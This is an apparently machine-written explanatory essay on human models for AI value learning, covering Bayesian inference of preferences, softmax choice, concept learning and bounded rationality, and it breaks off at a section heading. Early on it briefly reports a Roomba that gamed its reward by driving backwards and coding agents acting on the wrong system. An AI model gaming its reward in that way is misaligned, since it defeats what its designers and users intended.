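# Models of human cognition for AI: how people learn, reason and communicate, and why pragmatics matters for value learning

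## Why an assistant needs a model of the person it serves

Models of human cognition are formal accounts of how people learn, reason, choose and talk. Cognitive scientists build them to explain the mind. AI researchers use them because a machine that helps someone has to infer what she wants from her behaviour and words alone. Her words leave out a great deal, which is easy to miss because people routinely fill in such gaps for each other.

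Suppose someone at her desk tells a household robot, "Fetch me some coffee." The robot could satisfy the literal request with a bag of unground beans, the half-finished cup on her colleague's desk, or an excellent espresso from a café forty minutes away, but any of these would annoy her. The robot has to understand that she wants a hot drink fairly soon, that it shouldn't be one someone else is already drinking, and that she would rather go without than have the robot break a lamp on the way. She conveyed some of this without saying it, which linguists call implicature. The robot has to infer the rest from knowing what people usually want in that situation.

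The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019) says in *Provably Beneficial AI* that a robot very unsure about human preferences should take "fetch some coffee" as a sign that the person values coffee more than the robot would have guessed, other things being equal. The robot should otherwise leave things as they are. This is usually safe, he argues, because people have long shaped their surroundings, which therefore roughly reflect what they like. Even this modest reading of the instruction assumes that people ask for things they value and have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves.

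Machines without such knowledge go wrong in odd ways. Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* recounts an anecdote about a programmer who wanted his Roomba vacuum to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and punished collisions of the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backwards. Current systems know far more about people than a Roomba does, but they still guess when instructions are unclear. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tests five widely deployed coding-agent set-ups, including Claude Code and Codex, on 69 families of tasks in running software services. The instructions varied in clarity while the safe action stayed the same. Agents acted on the wrong target mainly when the instruction was vague about which system it referred to. Cues about how far the damage could spread, which would presumably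 make a human engineer slow down, had only a weak effect.

An assistant should often ask users what they want, but choosing a useful question also requires knowledge of people. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026) imagine a user who requests a picture of a family having breakfast. The assistant could ask what the family is eating or what wood the table is made of. If the picture is for a furniture catalogue, the table probably matters more. They define the value of a question as how much better the best available result would be, on average, after hearing the answer than without it. Estimating that improvement requires some idea of what the user cares about. In a test with 76 people and 456 sessions, users of their trained assistant matched reference images better while answering fewer questions. The assistant had practised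 on simulated users, which are themselves models of people, though rather rigid ones. Each was a language model instructed to answer what the assistant asked and volunteer nothing, and their patience varied.

### Wants, behaviour and the link between them

Researchers usually write down what a person wants as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number for how good it is. Hot coffee in two minutes might get 2, no coffee 0, and hot coffee plus a broken lamp −5. Economists call this kind of number utility. A *policy* is a rule that specifies which action an agent takes in each situation. The policy of the woman at the desk would be a complete account of what she would do in every kitchen on every morning. *Value learning* means inferring what people want from evidence such as their actions, words and ratings, instead of writing it down in advance.

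A *human model* is an assumption, usually a probability distribution, about how a person with given wants and beliefs behaves. It maps a reward function to a policy. Value learning goes the other way, inferring the reward function from behaviour, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) points out that this needs the model just as much.

The reward function is a simplification, possibly a bad one. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that people's values share no common scale, so a single number per outcome can represent what they care about only in narrow tasks where they are willing to trade one thing against another. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), which analyzes 94 alignment papers, opens with the criticism that the field has hardly examined what human values are. A single number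 does little harm in modeling a choice between tea and coffee, but it might do quite a lot in modeling a choice between a career and caring for a sick parent.

### One act, several wants

Suppose a camera records a woman walking from her house to a café that has already closed. We would infer that she wanted a drink, because we assume she didn't know it was closed. The machine-learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans use this case to illustrate a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. They point out that if the algorithm assumes she has full knowledge, it will conclude that she wanted something else, such as a walk.

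Their other cases work the same way. Someone takes a drug widely known to be ineffective. He may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill, or like the side effects, and each explanation implies something different about his preferences. Someone else keeps forgetting her passwords and resetting them, and an algorithm that doesn't account for forgetting could infer that her goal is to reset passwords.

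The record of behaviour in these cases is already accurate, so filming the walk from a better angle wouldn't help. The readings differ in what they assume about her beliefs or memory, and beliefs, like wants, can't be observed directly. Without any assumptions, the walk is consistent with any want, since she might, for example, hate cafés and have mistaken this one for a library.

Engineers who think they aren't using a human model generally are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of recommender systems, where many papers assume that the item a user is most likely to engage with is the one she finds most rewarding. This is a strong assumption about people, who can spend an evening on a video feed without finding it rewarding.

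### Bayes' rule and the softmax choice rule

The standard arithmetic for this kind of inference is Bayes' rule. In words: belief in a hypothesis after seeing some evidence is proportional to belief in it beforehand, multiplied by how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true. For an observer who sees an action *a* and wonders about the reward function *r* behind it:

P(r | a) = P(a | r) × P(r) / Σ P(a | r′) × P(r′)

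P(r) is the prior, the observer's belief before seeing the action. P(a | r) is the likelihood, the chance that a person with reward function *r* would do *a*. P(r | a) is the posterior, the observer's belief afterwards. The denominator sums over all the candidate reward functions, which makes the posteriors add up to 1 (*Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, 2015).

The model of the person supplies the likelihood, which is the probability that they would act as they did if they wanted a particular thing. Without a likelihood, an assistant can't calculate what a person's actions imply about what they want, so those actions are useless as evidence.

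What most researchers put in the slot is the *softmax choice rule*, also called Boltzmann or noisy rationality:

P(action) ∝ exp(β × utility)

The probability of each option is exp(β × utility) divided by the sum of exp(β × utility) over all the options. β (beta) is the *rationality parameter*, which sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows towards infinity, her probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. In between, she usually chooses sensibly, and big mistakes are rarer than small ones. The odds between any two options depend only on β and the difference in their utilities, so under this rule, having juice in the fridge doesn't change the odds of her choosing tea over coffee.

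A model of human choice should allow for noise so that one mistake doesn't permanently rule out a person's true preferences. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) shows that if the person is assumed to choose perfectly, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the option she picked is at least as good as every option she passed over. Under softmax, a mistaken choice is improbable but still possible. The paper also applies the rule to behaviour that doesn't look much like choosing. A person who switches off a robot could have left it running, so the robot can treat the event as a choice between those two futures and conclude that its plan was a poor one. However, the robot isn't shown which options she had in mind, and its inference suffers if it gets them wrong.

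*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still presents the rule as the standard model of human decision-making, though people also make systematic errors that random noise describes only roughly.

### Tea or coffee

A woman walks into a kitchen and goes to the kettle, not the coffee machine. Does she want tea? Say there are two possibilities, tea and coffee, equally likely beforehand. Whichever appliance serves her goal has utility 2 and the other has utility 0. With β = 1:

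P(kettle | wants tea) = exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39 = 0.88

P(kettle | wants coffee) = exp(0) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 1 / 8.39 = 0.12

Now Bayes' rule:

P(wants tea | kettle) = (0.88 × 0.5) / (0.88 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5) = 0.88

With β = 0.25 the exponent shrinks from 2 to 0.5. Since exp(0.5) is 1.65, the chance that she wants tea is 1.65 / 2.65, or 0.62. An observer who sees the same walk will therefore be fairly sure she wants tea if they think she is reliable, but will learn only a little if they think she is scatterbrained.

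More evidence helps both observers, but at different speeds. If she wants the same drink the next morning and walks to the kettle again, the first observer's probability for tea rises to 0.98 and the second's to 0.73. Prior knowledge can outweigh a single walk. If the observer knows she wants coffee nine mornings out of ten, one trip to the kettle raises the probability of tea only to 0.45, even with β = 1, so coffee is still slightly more likely.

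The assumption about her beliefs matters at least as much as β. Suppose the coffee machine broke yesterday, she knows it, and there is a jar of instant coffee in the cupboard. She would then go to the kettle for either drink, so the two likelihoods are equal, the posterior stays at 0.5, and her walk gives no information about which drink she wants. An observer who doesn't know the machine is broken will do the arithmetic correctly and still arrive at 0.88 for tea.

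The formula contains only the product of β and utility, so a utility of 2 with β = 0.25 gives the same choice probabilities as a utility of 0.5 with β = 1. In this model, a half-asleep person who badly wants tea can choose it as often as an alert person who mildly prefers it. The utility inferred from someone's choices therefore depends on the β we assume. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports that learning β from data improves reward inference, even for many kinds of biased behaviour that the softmax rule doesn't strictly describe. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* varies β from one judgement to the next, according to how reliable each is likely to be.

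### What the formulas describe

Exponentials can describe the woman's behavior even if she doesn't calculate them as she crosses the kitchen. Cognitive scientists explain this using a distinction from the neuroscientist David Marr (1982), who illustrated it with a supermarket cash register. The *computational* level concerns what the register does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because shoppers expect that buying nothing costs nothing, that the order of the goods doesn't affect the bill, and that returning an item cancels its price. Those expectations define addition. The *algorithmic* level concerns how the register adds, for instance by using Arabic numerals and working from right to left, carrying the tens. The *implementation* level concerns the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. A child adding with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register without any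 wires or transistors.

Marr thought the computational level was the most important, and compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) places Bayesian models of cognition at that level. These models describe a problem the mind faces (here, guessing what people want from what they do) and what a good solution would look like, but not the steps the mind goes through or what the neurons are doing. They are still useful if the mind only approximates Bayes' rule because, as Ku and colleagues point out, where behaviour departs from the ideal, it gives clues to the underlying algorithm.

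A model of a good solution to a problem is useful for value learning because it is easy to write down and carries over to new situations, but it leaves out the shortcuts that cause people's actual mistakes. Some researchers therefore build models that are closer to how people actually make decisions. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) uses models that apply a learned rule to each feature of a case, then combine the results with a fixed rule. On decisions about who should receive a kidney, these models matched or beat the accuracy of earlier ones and remained readable by humans.

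### Predicting people, reading them, and thinking as they do

In *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, Ho and Griffiths (2021) describe engineers who come to them wanting the latest model of human behaviour in a format they can plug in. Ho and Griffiths have to reply that there isn't one. Part of the difficulty is that engineers want such a model for different purposes.

One use of a model of a person is to predict what she will do, given what she wants and believes. Ho and Griffiths call this a forward model. A self-driving car needs one for pedestrians. If prediction is all that matters and there is enough data, the model needn't contain much psychology. Ho and Griffiths report that an unconstrained neural network trained on choices between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles predicted people's choices better than any existing psychological theory, but that a mixture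 of the classic theories did equally well and reached that accuracy faster.

Inferring what someone wants takes an inverse model, and predictive accuracy is not enough. Suppose a woman forgets to switch the kettle on one morning in five. An accurate model would predict this, but to know that it should switch the kettle on for her, an assistant must also class the forgetting as a mistake rather than a preference. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a perfectly accurate model of a person would only allow a machine to mimic her, and that doing better requires a model of her errors, which "isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair." *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) likewise distinguishes imitation, where the inferred preferences needn't be the person's real ones, from learning what she wants, where they must be. Accurate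 human models are still an open research topic after decades of work in several sciences, according to *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

A cognitive model can also be a blueprint for a machine that thinks as people do. This is attractive because humans already solve the inverse problem from very little data. Watching someone hesitate between two cupboards for a few seconds is often enough. Ho and Griffiths attribute this ability to rich background knowledge and suggest that engineers could try to re-create it. A machine doesn't strictly have to think like a person to interpret one, but people will interpret the machine with the same habits they use on each other. If a robot heads for the kettle, a woman at her desk will assume it is making tea. Some roboticists therefore design their robots' movements so that an onlooker can tell early on what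 they are about to do.

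## How people learn concepts from a few examples

Suppose a child hears someone say "dog" as a Dalmatian called Max runs past. The word could mean dogs, Dalmatians, animals, spotted things, running things or just Max, as Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. Yet children of two or three often get the meaning about right from one or two such episodes. They must rely heavily on background knowledge, as people do when they infer each other's wants from a few seconds of behaviour. The leading account of how they use this knowledge again applies Bayes' rule, but here the hypotheses are about what a concept covers.

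### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum studied this with a guessing game. A computer program accepts some of the whole numbers up to 100. The player sees a few accepted numbers, picked at random, then rates how likely the program is to accept others. When the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, nearly everyone concludes that the program accepts powers of two, including 32 but not 10. This doesn't follow logically, since the program might accept all even numbers, or every number under 80.

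There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. If the program accepts only the six, a random draw produces 16 one time in 6. If it accepts all the even numbers, a random draw produces 16 one time in 50. One example therefore favours "powers of two" by 50/6, or about 8 to 1. Every further example multiplies the ratio by the same amount, so after four it is (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1. In general, if a hypothesis *h* contains |h| numbers, the likelihood of *n* examples X is:

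P(X | h) = (1 / |h|)ⁿ if *h* contains all the examples, and 0 otherwise

Tenenbaum calls this the *size principle*. When several hypotheses fit the examples, the smaller ones get more support, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. If the program accepted all even numbers, it would be quite a coincidence for four random ones to be powers of two. The prior still matters, so a player who initially thinks "even numbers" is ten times more plausible than "powers of two" will still lean slightly towards it after seeing 16. After seeing four powers of two, she will favour "powers of two" by about 480 to 1.

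To judge a new number, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the hypotheses that contain it. After 16 alone, many hypotheses remain plausible and they disagree, so the ratings should be uncertain. Tenenbaum's players did rate most numbers about equally, with 8 a little above 9 and 17 above 87. After the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, one hypothesis has almost all the probability, and the players' ratings were close to 0 or 1. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, no simple rule fits but many similar intervals do, and the ratings fell gradually with distance from the examples. The same formula produces both rule-following and judgements of similarity, which psychologists had often attributed to separate mental systems.

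The model's predictions matched the ratings closely, with an R² of 0.91. This fell to 0.74 without the size principle, and to 0.47 when the model kept the principle but used only the single best hypothesis. However, the study had only eight participants, who each rated 30 test numbers.

The size principle depends on an assumption about where the examples come from, namely that someone draws them at random from the concept. Suppose a friend instead picks numbers with no regard to the concept and asks the program about each. Then the program is certain to say yes to 16 under either hypothesis, so its answer favours neither, and the same goes for 8, 2 and 64. She can tell the hypotheses apart only by trying a number on which they disagree, such as 10. (Examples that a teacher has chosen to be helpful call for a different likelihood again.)

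People may not rely on the assumption as heavily as the formula does. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, used a larger public dataset from the game, with 255 sets of examples. They scored the mismatch between model and people from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (the worst possible). The standard model scored 0.36. Dropping the size principle reduced the mismatch slightly, to 0.33, but keeping it and adjusting the prior towards mathematical rules reduced it further, to 0.30. Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, examined individual cases in the same data. After 8, 80 and 48, the Bayesian model assigns a probability of 0.89 to "multiples of 8", but people also accept other even numbers, numbers ending in 8 and all the numbers in the 80s. People probably do notice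 suspicious coincidences, but keep broader hypotheses in mind for longer than the formula predicts.

### Three Dalmatians

Xu and Tenenbaum looked for the same effect in word learning. They asked 22 students to help a puppet that speaks another language pick out objects from 24 photographs. The students saw one or three examples of a new word such as "fep". After one Dalmatian, they chose the other Dalmatians 96% of the time, other dogs 76% of the time and other animals 9% of the time. After three Dalmatians, the figures were 95%, 16% and 1%. These are averages that include matching trials with vegetables and vehicles. When the three examples were different kinds of dog, the students chose 91% of the dogs and 4% of the other animals. When the examples were three different animals, they chose most of the animals.

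The size principle explains the fall from 76% to 16%. If a learner thinks dogs are ten times as numerous as Dalmatians, one example favours the narrow meaning by 10 to 1 and three favour it by 1,000 to 1. The fall is hard to explain in other ways, because every meaning that fits the first Dalmatian also fits the second and third. A learner who only crosses off refuted meanings would therefore not change her mind. Neither would one who tracks which features go with the word, since the features of dogs and of Dalmatians have both accompanied "fep" every time. Xu and Tenenbaum report that three- and four-year-olds playing with real toys also behave broadly as the theory predicts.

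Xu and Tenenbaum derived the possible meanings in their model from the students' similarity ratings. After the word task, each student rated how similar the two objects were in each of 403 pairs, and was told to use the same aspects that had mattered in choosing words. Xu and Tenenbaum then used the ratings to group the objects into a tree, with Dalmatians inside dogs inside animals. The model explains how people choose a level of the tree, but not where the tree comes from.

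### Where the priors come from

The size principle is useful only with a prior that favors some hypotheses over others. The smallest set that contains 16, 8, 2 and 64 is the set of those four numbers, and the size principle favors it over "powers of two" by (6/4)⁴, or about 5 to 1. A learner who gave every possible set the same prior would always conclude that the concept covers only the examples she has seen. Xu and Tenenbaum conclude that learning from examples requires a prior that concentrates on relatively few hypotheses.

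Tenenbaum's model of the number game had 5,083 hypotheses, of which 5,050 were intervals such as "16 to 23" and 33 were mathematical properties. He gave half the total probability to each group, so a single mathematical property started out about 150 times as probable as an average interval. This is a simple *hierarchical prior*, in which beliefs about kinds of concept determine beliefs about particular concepts.

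People can learn the upper level too. Suppose a player thinks it equally likely that the experimenter uses mathematical rules 90% of the time or 10% of the time. If the answer in each of the first three rounds is a mathematical rule, this favours the 90% hypothesis by 9³, or 729, to 1. Her prior for a mathematical rule therefore rises from 50% to about 90% before she sees the fourth round's first number. Children might learn some of their habits this way. Two-year-olds tend to extend a new name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour or texture, a habit they could have learned from the names they already knew.

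A fixed list of hypotheses is still implausible, because people easily grasp new concepts, such as "the largest blue object in the set". Goodman and Tenenbaum (2008) represent concepts as rules built from simpler parts, and other researchers have extended the idea to small programs. A grammar generates the rules through a series of random choices, and a rule's prior is the chance that the grammar produces it.

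Suppose there are nine features, such as "blue" and "circle". At each step, the grammar writes one feature at random (probability 1/2), joins two further pieces with "and" (1/4), or joins them with "or" (1/4). It produces "blue" with probability 1/2 × 1/9 = 1/18, and "blue or circle" with probability 1/4 × 1/18 × 1/18 = 1/1,296. The shorter rule starts out 72 times as probable because it takes fewer choices. This fits a classic finding, which Lake and colleagues also revisit, that people sorting objects by shape, colour and size learn one-feature rules fastest and learn most slowly when no short rule exists.

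The size principle also works well when concepts are represented as programs. *Compositional diversity in visual concept learning* (2023) treats a new visual concept as a program that assembles shapes into figures, and measures the concept's size by the number of different figures the program can produce. In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), the hypotheses are written in ordinary language, so they can express unusual concepts such as "odds but also 16".

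*Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum, 2015) is the best-known test of the idea that concepts are programs. It modelled a handwritten character as a program for drawing it, which builds strokes from smaller movements and has rules for joining them. The model learned from other alphabets which strokes and joins are common. It then saw one copy of an unfamiliar character and had to find another copy among 20 characters from the same alphabet. People made errors on this task 4.5% of the time, the model 3.3%, and a neural network trained to make such comparisons 8%. In another test, people and the model each drew new examples of a character after seeing one. Judges who tried to identify the model's drawings were right about 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

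Success on such tasks doesn't prove that people have programs in their heads. *How does the primate brain combine generative and discriminative computations in vision?* describes a rival explanation, in which the brain already has excellent visual features and learns a new category by quickly adjusting a few connections on top of them. On one benchmark of this idea, with fewer than ten examples, people still learned new objects faster than the strongest networks tested.

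### Networks that learn to combine

In 1988, before these experiments, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, so anyone who understands "skip" and "jump backwards" can also understand "skip backwards". They thought neural networks lacked this ability and were therefore poor models of the mind.

*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) argues that a standard neural network can learn to combine new words systematically, as people do. In one experiment, 25 people studied 14 instructions in an invented language, each paired with the row of coloured circles it stood for. If "dax" is red and "zup" is yellow, "dax blicket zup" might be red, yellow, red. Participants then carried out ten new instructions, and 80.7% of their answers followed the rules exactly. Lake and Baroni trained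 the network on many small puzzles like this, each with its own hidden rules, so that it had to work out the meanings afresh every time. It followed the rules in 82.4% of its sampled answers. It also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as translating each word into exactly one circle. This resemblance is less impressive than it sounds, because Lake and Baroni had put such mistakes into the training answers at roughly the human rate.

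Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, doubt that the network is systematic at all. They found that 179 of 200 validation puzzles used combinations of operations that had already appeared in training, if you ignore which words and colours stood for what, so the network may have remembered patterns and filled in new labels. On the worst puzzle it got only 41% of answers right, and it kept treating a word for "twice" as if it meant "thrice". Lake and Baroni report that their best network inferred some rules that weren't in its training. Still, a learner that understood how the parts combine shouldn't fail so badly on a familiar type of puzzle.

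*Compositional-ARC* (2025) extends the method from invented languages to abstract spatial puzzles, on the grounds that the language models of the time still struggled to generalise systematically. Bazigaran and Sohn found a different weakness in OpenAI's o1-mini. After one example in the number game, it mostly accepted only that number, whereas people would already be considering possible rules and nearby numbers. Because o1-mini is an older model, this result is weak evidence about current ones.

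By 2026 some researchers on both sides of the old argument were combining Bayesian models with neural networks. Lake and colleagues first train a network to imitate a Bayesian model, using examples generated from that model, and then train it further on people's answers. On number-game examples it hadn't seen, the network's answers correlated with human judgements at 0.81, against 0.66 for the Bayesian model. A network trained only on the human answers reached 0.54, so starting from the Bayesian model helped. The further training shifted weight from powers and multiples towards simpler ideas such as "even" and "ends in 8". In the invented-language task, the network learned people's typical mistakes from 166 people's answers, without anyone having to program them in.

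### Can a Bayesian model fit anything?

All these models depend heavily on a prior that the researcher chooses. The psychologists Matt Jones and Bradley Love made this a central complaint in *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011). They argued that Bayes' rule alone predicts very little about behaviour, and that most of a model's predictions come from its assumptions about hypotheses and priors. If a researcher can adjust those assumptions until the model matches the data, a good match is weak evidence that people learn in a Bayesian way. They also objected that many such models ignore how the mind represents hypotheses and carries out the computation.

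The number game shows how easily a prior can be adjusted to fit people's judgments. Suppose the only possible concepts are "powers of two" and "even numbers", and people who have seen the number 16 think the two are equally likely. A prior of 0.107 for powers of two reproduces this exactly. If people had instead given powers of two a probability of 20% or 90%, another prior would have fit just as well, so the match is not evidence for the model. But once the prior is fixed, the model must give powers of two a probability of 99.8% after 16, 8, 2 and 64, and that prediction would fail if people were still undecided. Defenders of Bayesian models, including Tenenbaum, made a similar reply to Jones and Love. The general framework may be too flexible to refute, but a particular model with fixed assumptions makes predictions that can fail.

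Lake and colleagues came close to directly testing whether free priors let a model fit any data. They let the prior of each of 5,084 number hypotheses vary freely, fitted the priors to people's answers for 178 sets of examples, and then checked the predictions on 51 new sets. The correlation with people's judgements rose only from 0.66 to 0.67, so free priors evidently can't fit arbitrary data when the list of hypotheses and the likelihood stay fixed. When they freed the likelihoods too, which took more than half a million parameters, the correlation rose to 0.78. But a hypothesis labelled "even numbers" could then favour any numbers at all, so it is unclear what psychological claim was left.

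Jones and Love's complaint therefore seems wrong about priors alone but fair about the rest of the models. Researchers do search through alternatives. In one large study of logical concepts, they compared 21 Bayesian models, and the best-performing one treated about half of the labels on objects as random noise. Independent evidence about people's hypotheses helps with this problem, as does testing the models on new people and new concepts. An engineer who uses one of these models in an assistant also adopts its list of concepts, which may differ from the user's.

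### When the machine has the wrong concepts

People understand what they want in terms of their own concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) shows how a machine that overlooks this can observe a person correctly and still get their values wrong.

In one example, Alice is walking through a city to get coffee. She much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant, but the bakery is in a closed courtyard that she can reach only through an unlocked building. Alice thinks she can't walk through any building, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the way through, and assumes she does too, will wrongly conclude that she prefers the fast-food restaurant.

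The remedy is to infer two things at once. Let *r* be her reward function and *t* her *construal*, the simplified picture of the world that she uses to plan. Then:

P(r, t | path) ∝ P(path | r, t) × P(r, t)

Standard inverse reinforcement learning sets *t* equal to the real world and infers only *r*. To see the difference, suppose we watch Alice in three cities. In the first, the bakery is on the street and she goes there. In the other two it is in a courtyard and she goes for fast food. Assume that when both places seem reachable she picks her favourite 90% of the time, and that when only one seems reachable she goes there. The probabilities of what we saw are:

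| Alice's favourite | Knows about the passages | Doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Fast food | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.1 |

An observer who starts out undecided and considers only the middle column will be 90% sure she prefers fast food. One who gives all four cells equal priors will be 83% sure she prefers the bakery. Even an observer who thinks only one person in ten is unaware of the passages will slightly favor the bakery, at 54%.

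Rane and colleagues also give a limit on how much worse the machine can do by ignoring construals. The limit is proportional to the largest reward, to the mismatch between the real world and the person's picture of it, and to γ / (1 − γ)², where γ (between 0 and 1) sets how much future rewards count. That last factor is 90 when γ is 0.9 and 9,900 when γ is 0.99. The limit describes the worst case, so a large value doesn't mean the typical error is large.

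Rane and colleagues tested the idea in simple mazes, where light-blue notches in dark-blue blocks stood for the unlocked buildings. One walker ignored the notches and could reach her favourite goal in only one of three mazes. The standard algorithm was confidently wrong about which goal she preferred, while the joint algorithm, which also inferred her construal, got it right. The researchers then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each walker preferred. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% answered correctly, and in the hard one 70% did. The joint algorithm's answers correlated with people's at 0.97, against 0.76 for the standard one, but each figure rests on only four scenarios. The instructions also told participants that notches were hard to see and that a goal might therefore seem out of reach, so the experiment shows that people can use this possibility once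 they know of it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves.

Whether Alice lacks a concept is also debatable. She knows what an unlocked building is but doesn't realise that this one is open, just as the woman who walked to the café didn't realise it was closed. A clearer case would be a man who eats chicken at one restaurant and refuses it at another because he keeps halal, which depends partly on how the animal was slaughtered. If a machine sorted food only by ingredients and price, his choices would look inconsistent, and under the softmax choice rule it might attribute them to a low β.

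In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and machines must align their concepts before they can attempt to align values. Their earlier model suggests that this order is less strict, since it infers concepts and values together from the same behaviour. But the researchers gave it only two construals to choose from. A machine that assigns "halal" a prior of zero, and can't build the concept from concepts it already has, won't learn it, however many meals it observes.

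## How people reason and choose with limited time and attention

An assistant that shares a person's concepts can still misread her if it is wrong about how she makes decisions. The softmax choice rule treats her mistakes as random slips around the best option. But many mistakes are systematic, and some hardly count as mistakes because avoiding them would take more thought than it is worth.

### Leaving the umbrella at home

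Suppose there is a 30% chance of rain. Getting soaked would cost a woman 10 units of utility, and carrying an umbrella costs 2. Going without therefore costs 3 on average, so she should take the umbrella. This is the classic idea of perfect rationality, in which people choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

Here u(o) is the utility of an outcome *o*, p(o | a) is the chance that action *a* leads to it, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. A perfectly rational woman takes the umbrella every time. A woman who follows the softmax rule with β = 1 takes it on a random 73% of such days.

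A *systematic bias* is an error that consistently goes in the same direction. If someone treats every chance of rain below 50% as zero, they will leave their umbrella behind on all of those days, and watching them for longer won't average the error away. Psychologists have reported dozens of biases, according to Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, though later analyses have disputed whether many of them are irrational.

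Lieder and Griffiths themselves favour *resource rationality*, the idea that a mind makes the best use of its limited time and computing power. What it optimises is the way of deciding, *h*, and thinking counts as a cost:

value(h) = E[u(result of h)] − E[cost of h]

E stands for the average. If working out the umbrella problem properly takes effort worth 1.5 units, the calculation yields −2 − 1.5 = −3.5. A habit of glancing at the sky takes almost no effort, and it yields −3 if the sky looks clear and she leaves the umbrella behind. She is better off with the habit, even though it gave the wrong answer this morning. She doesn't have to do this sum herself, which would mean thinking about how much to think. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution, childhood development and learning have already found good habits for most decisions.

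Someone watching one morning's footage from a camera by the front door couldn't distinguish a random slip from a bias or a sensible habit. The difference matters to anyone trying to help, because a reminder would be useful to the woman who slips at random but would only annoy the one who rounds 30% down to zero.

### When one guess is enough

In *One and Done?*, Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014) study how much someone should think before choosing between two options when thinking takes time. They model thinking as imagining how things might turn out. For example, a driver heading for the airport imagines the traffic once and takes the bridge if it is faster than the tunnel in that imagined outcome. Each imagined outcome is a *sample*, and people imagine likelier outcomes more often.

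Suppose that, given everything a driver knows, the bridge is 70% likely to be the faster route. An ideal reasoner would always take the bridge and be right 70% of the time. A driver who relies on one sample from her beliefs would take it only 70% of the time and be right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Psychologists call this *probability matching*, and it looks like a failure of reasoning.

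Now give her a long series of quick choices between two buttons, with a point for each right answer and a point off for each wrong one. Pressing a button takes four seconds and drawing a sample takes one. Some choices are nearly toss-ups and others nearly certain, with the better button's chance of being right ranging evenly from 50% to 100%. The formulas of Vul and colleagues then give:

| Samples per choice | Right answers | Seconds per choice | Points per minute |
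|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 67% | 5 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 70% | 7 | 3.4 |
| 5 | 71% | 9 | 2.9 |

Unlimited sampling would raise her accuracy only to 75%, so the first sample provides nearly all the benefit. With these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that one sample is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as sampling. If pressing a button took a minute, seven samples would be best.

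An observer who assumes softmax choice would underestimate how much this player values points. On choices where one button is right 70% of the time, she picks it at odds of 7 to 3. If the observer assumes β = 5, they would infer from those odds that a point is worth about a fifth of its real value to her, even though she is collecting points as fast as she can.

People seem to think this way in some experiments. Vul and colleagues describe a reanalysis of data from more than 100 people who learned to sort objects into two categories. The participants' average answers matched a Bayesian model that weighs every possible rule, but each person's answers looked as if they came from just one or a few rules. Bayesian models of concept learning may therefore describe groups better than individuals. Michael Mozer and colleagues argued in 2008 that a theory with two samples per person is a different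 theory from the Bayesian one. This seems right for an assistant that serves one person, because that person's next answer depends on the rule she happened to adopt.

The complaint that Jones and Love made about Bayesian models can also be made against resource rationality, since a researcher who can choose how much time and effort thinking is assumed to take can explain a great deal. Lieder and Griffiths' procedure includes revising those assumptions when the predictions fail. They call the approach a method for building models, and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are. The evidence is mixed. A computer search for efficient ways to choose between gambles found a strategy nobody had described before, which is to look only at the most likely outcome and take the first gamble that pays enough. A follow-up experiment found that people use this strategy on the kind of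 problem where it works best. But when people judge whether more dots are moving left or right, they gather more evidence than the best trade-off between speed and accuracy would justify.

### Bed at midnight

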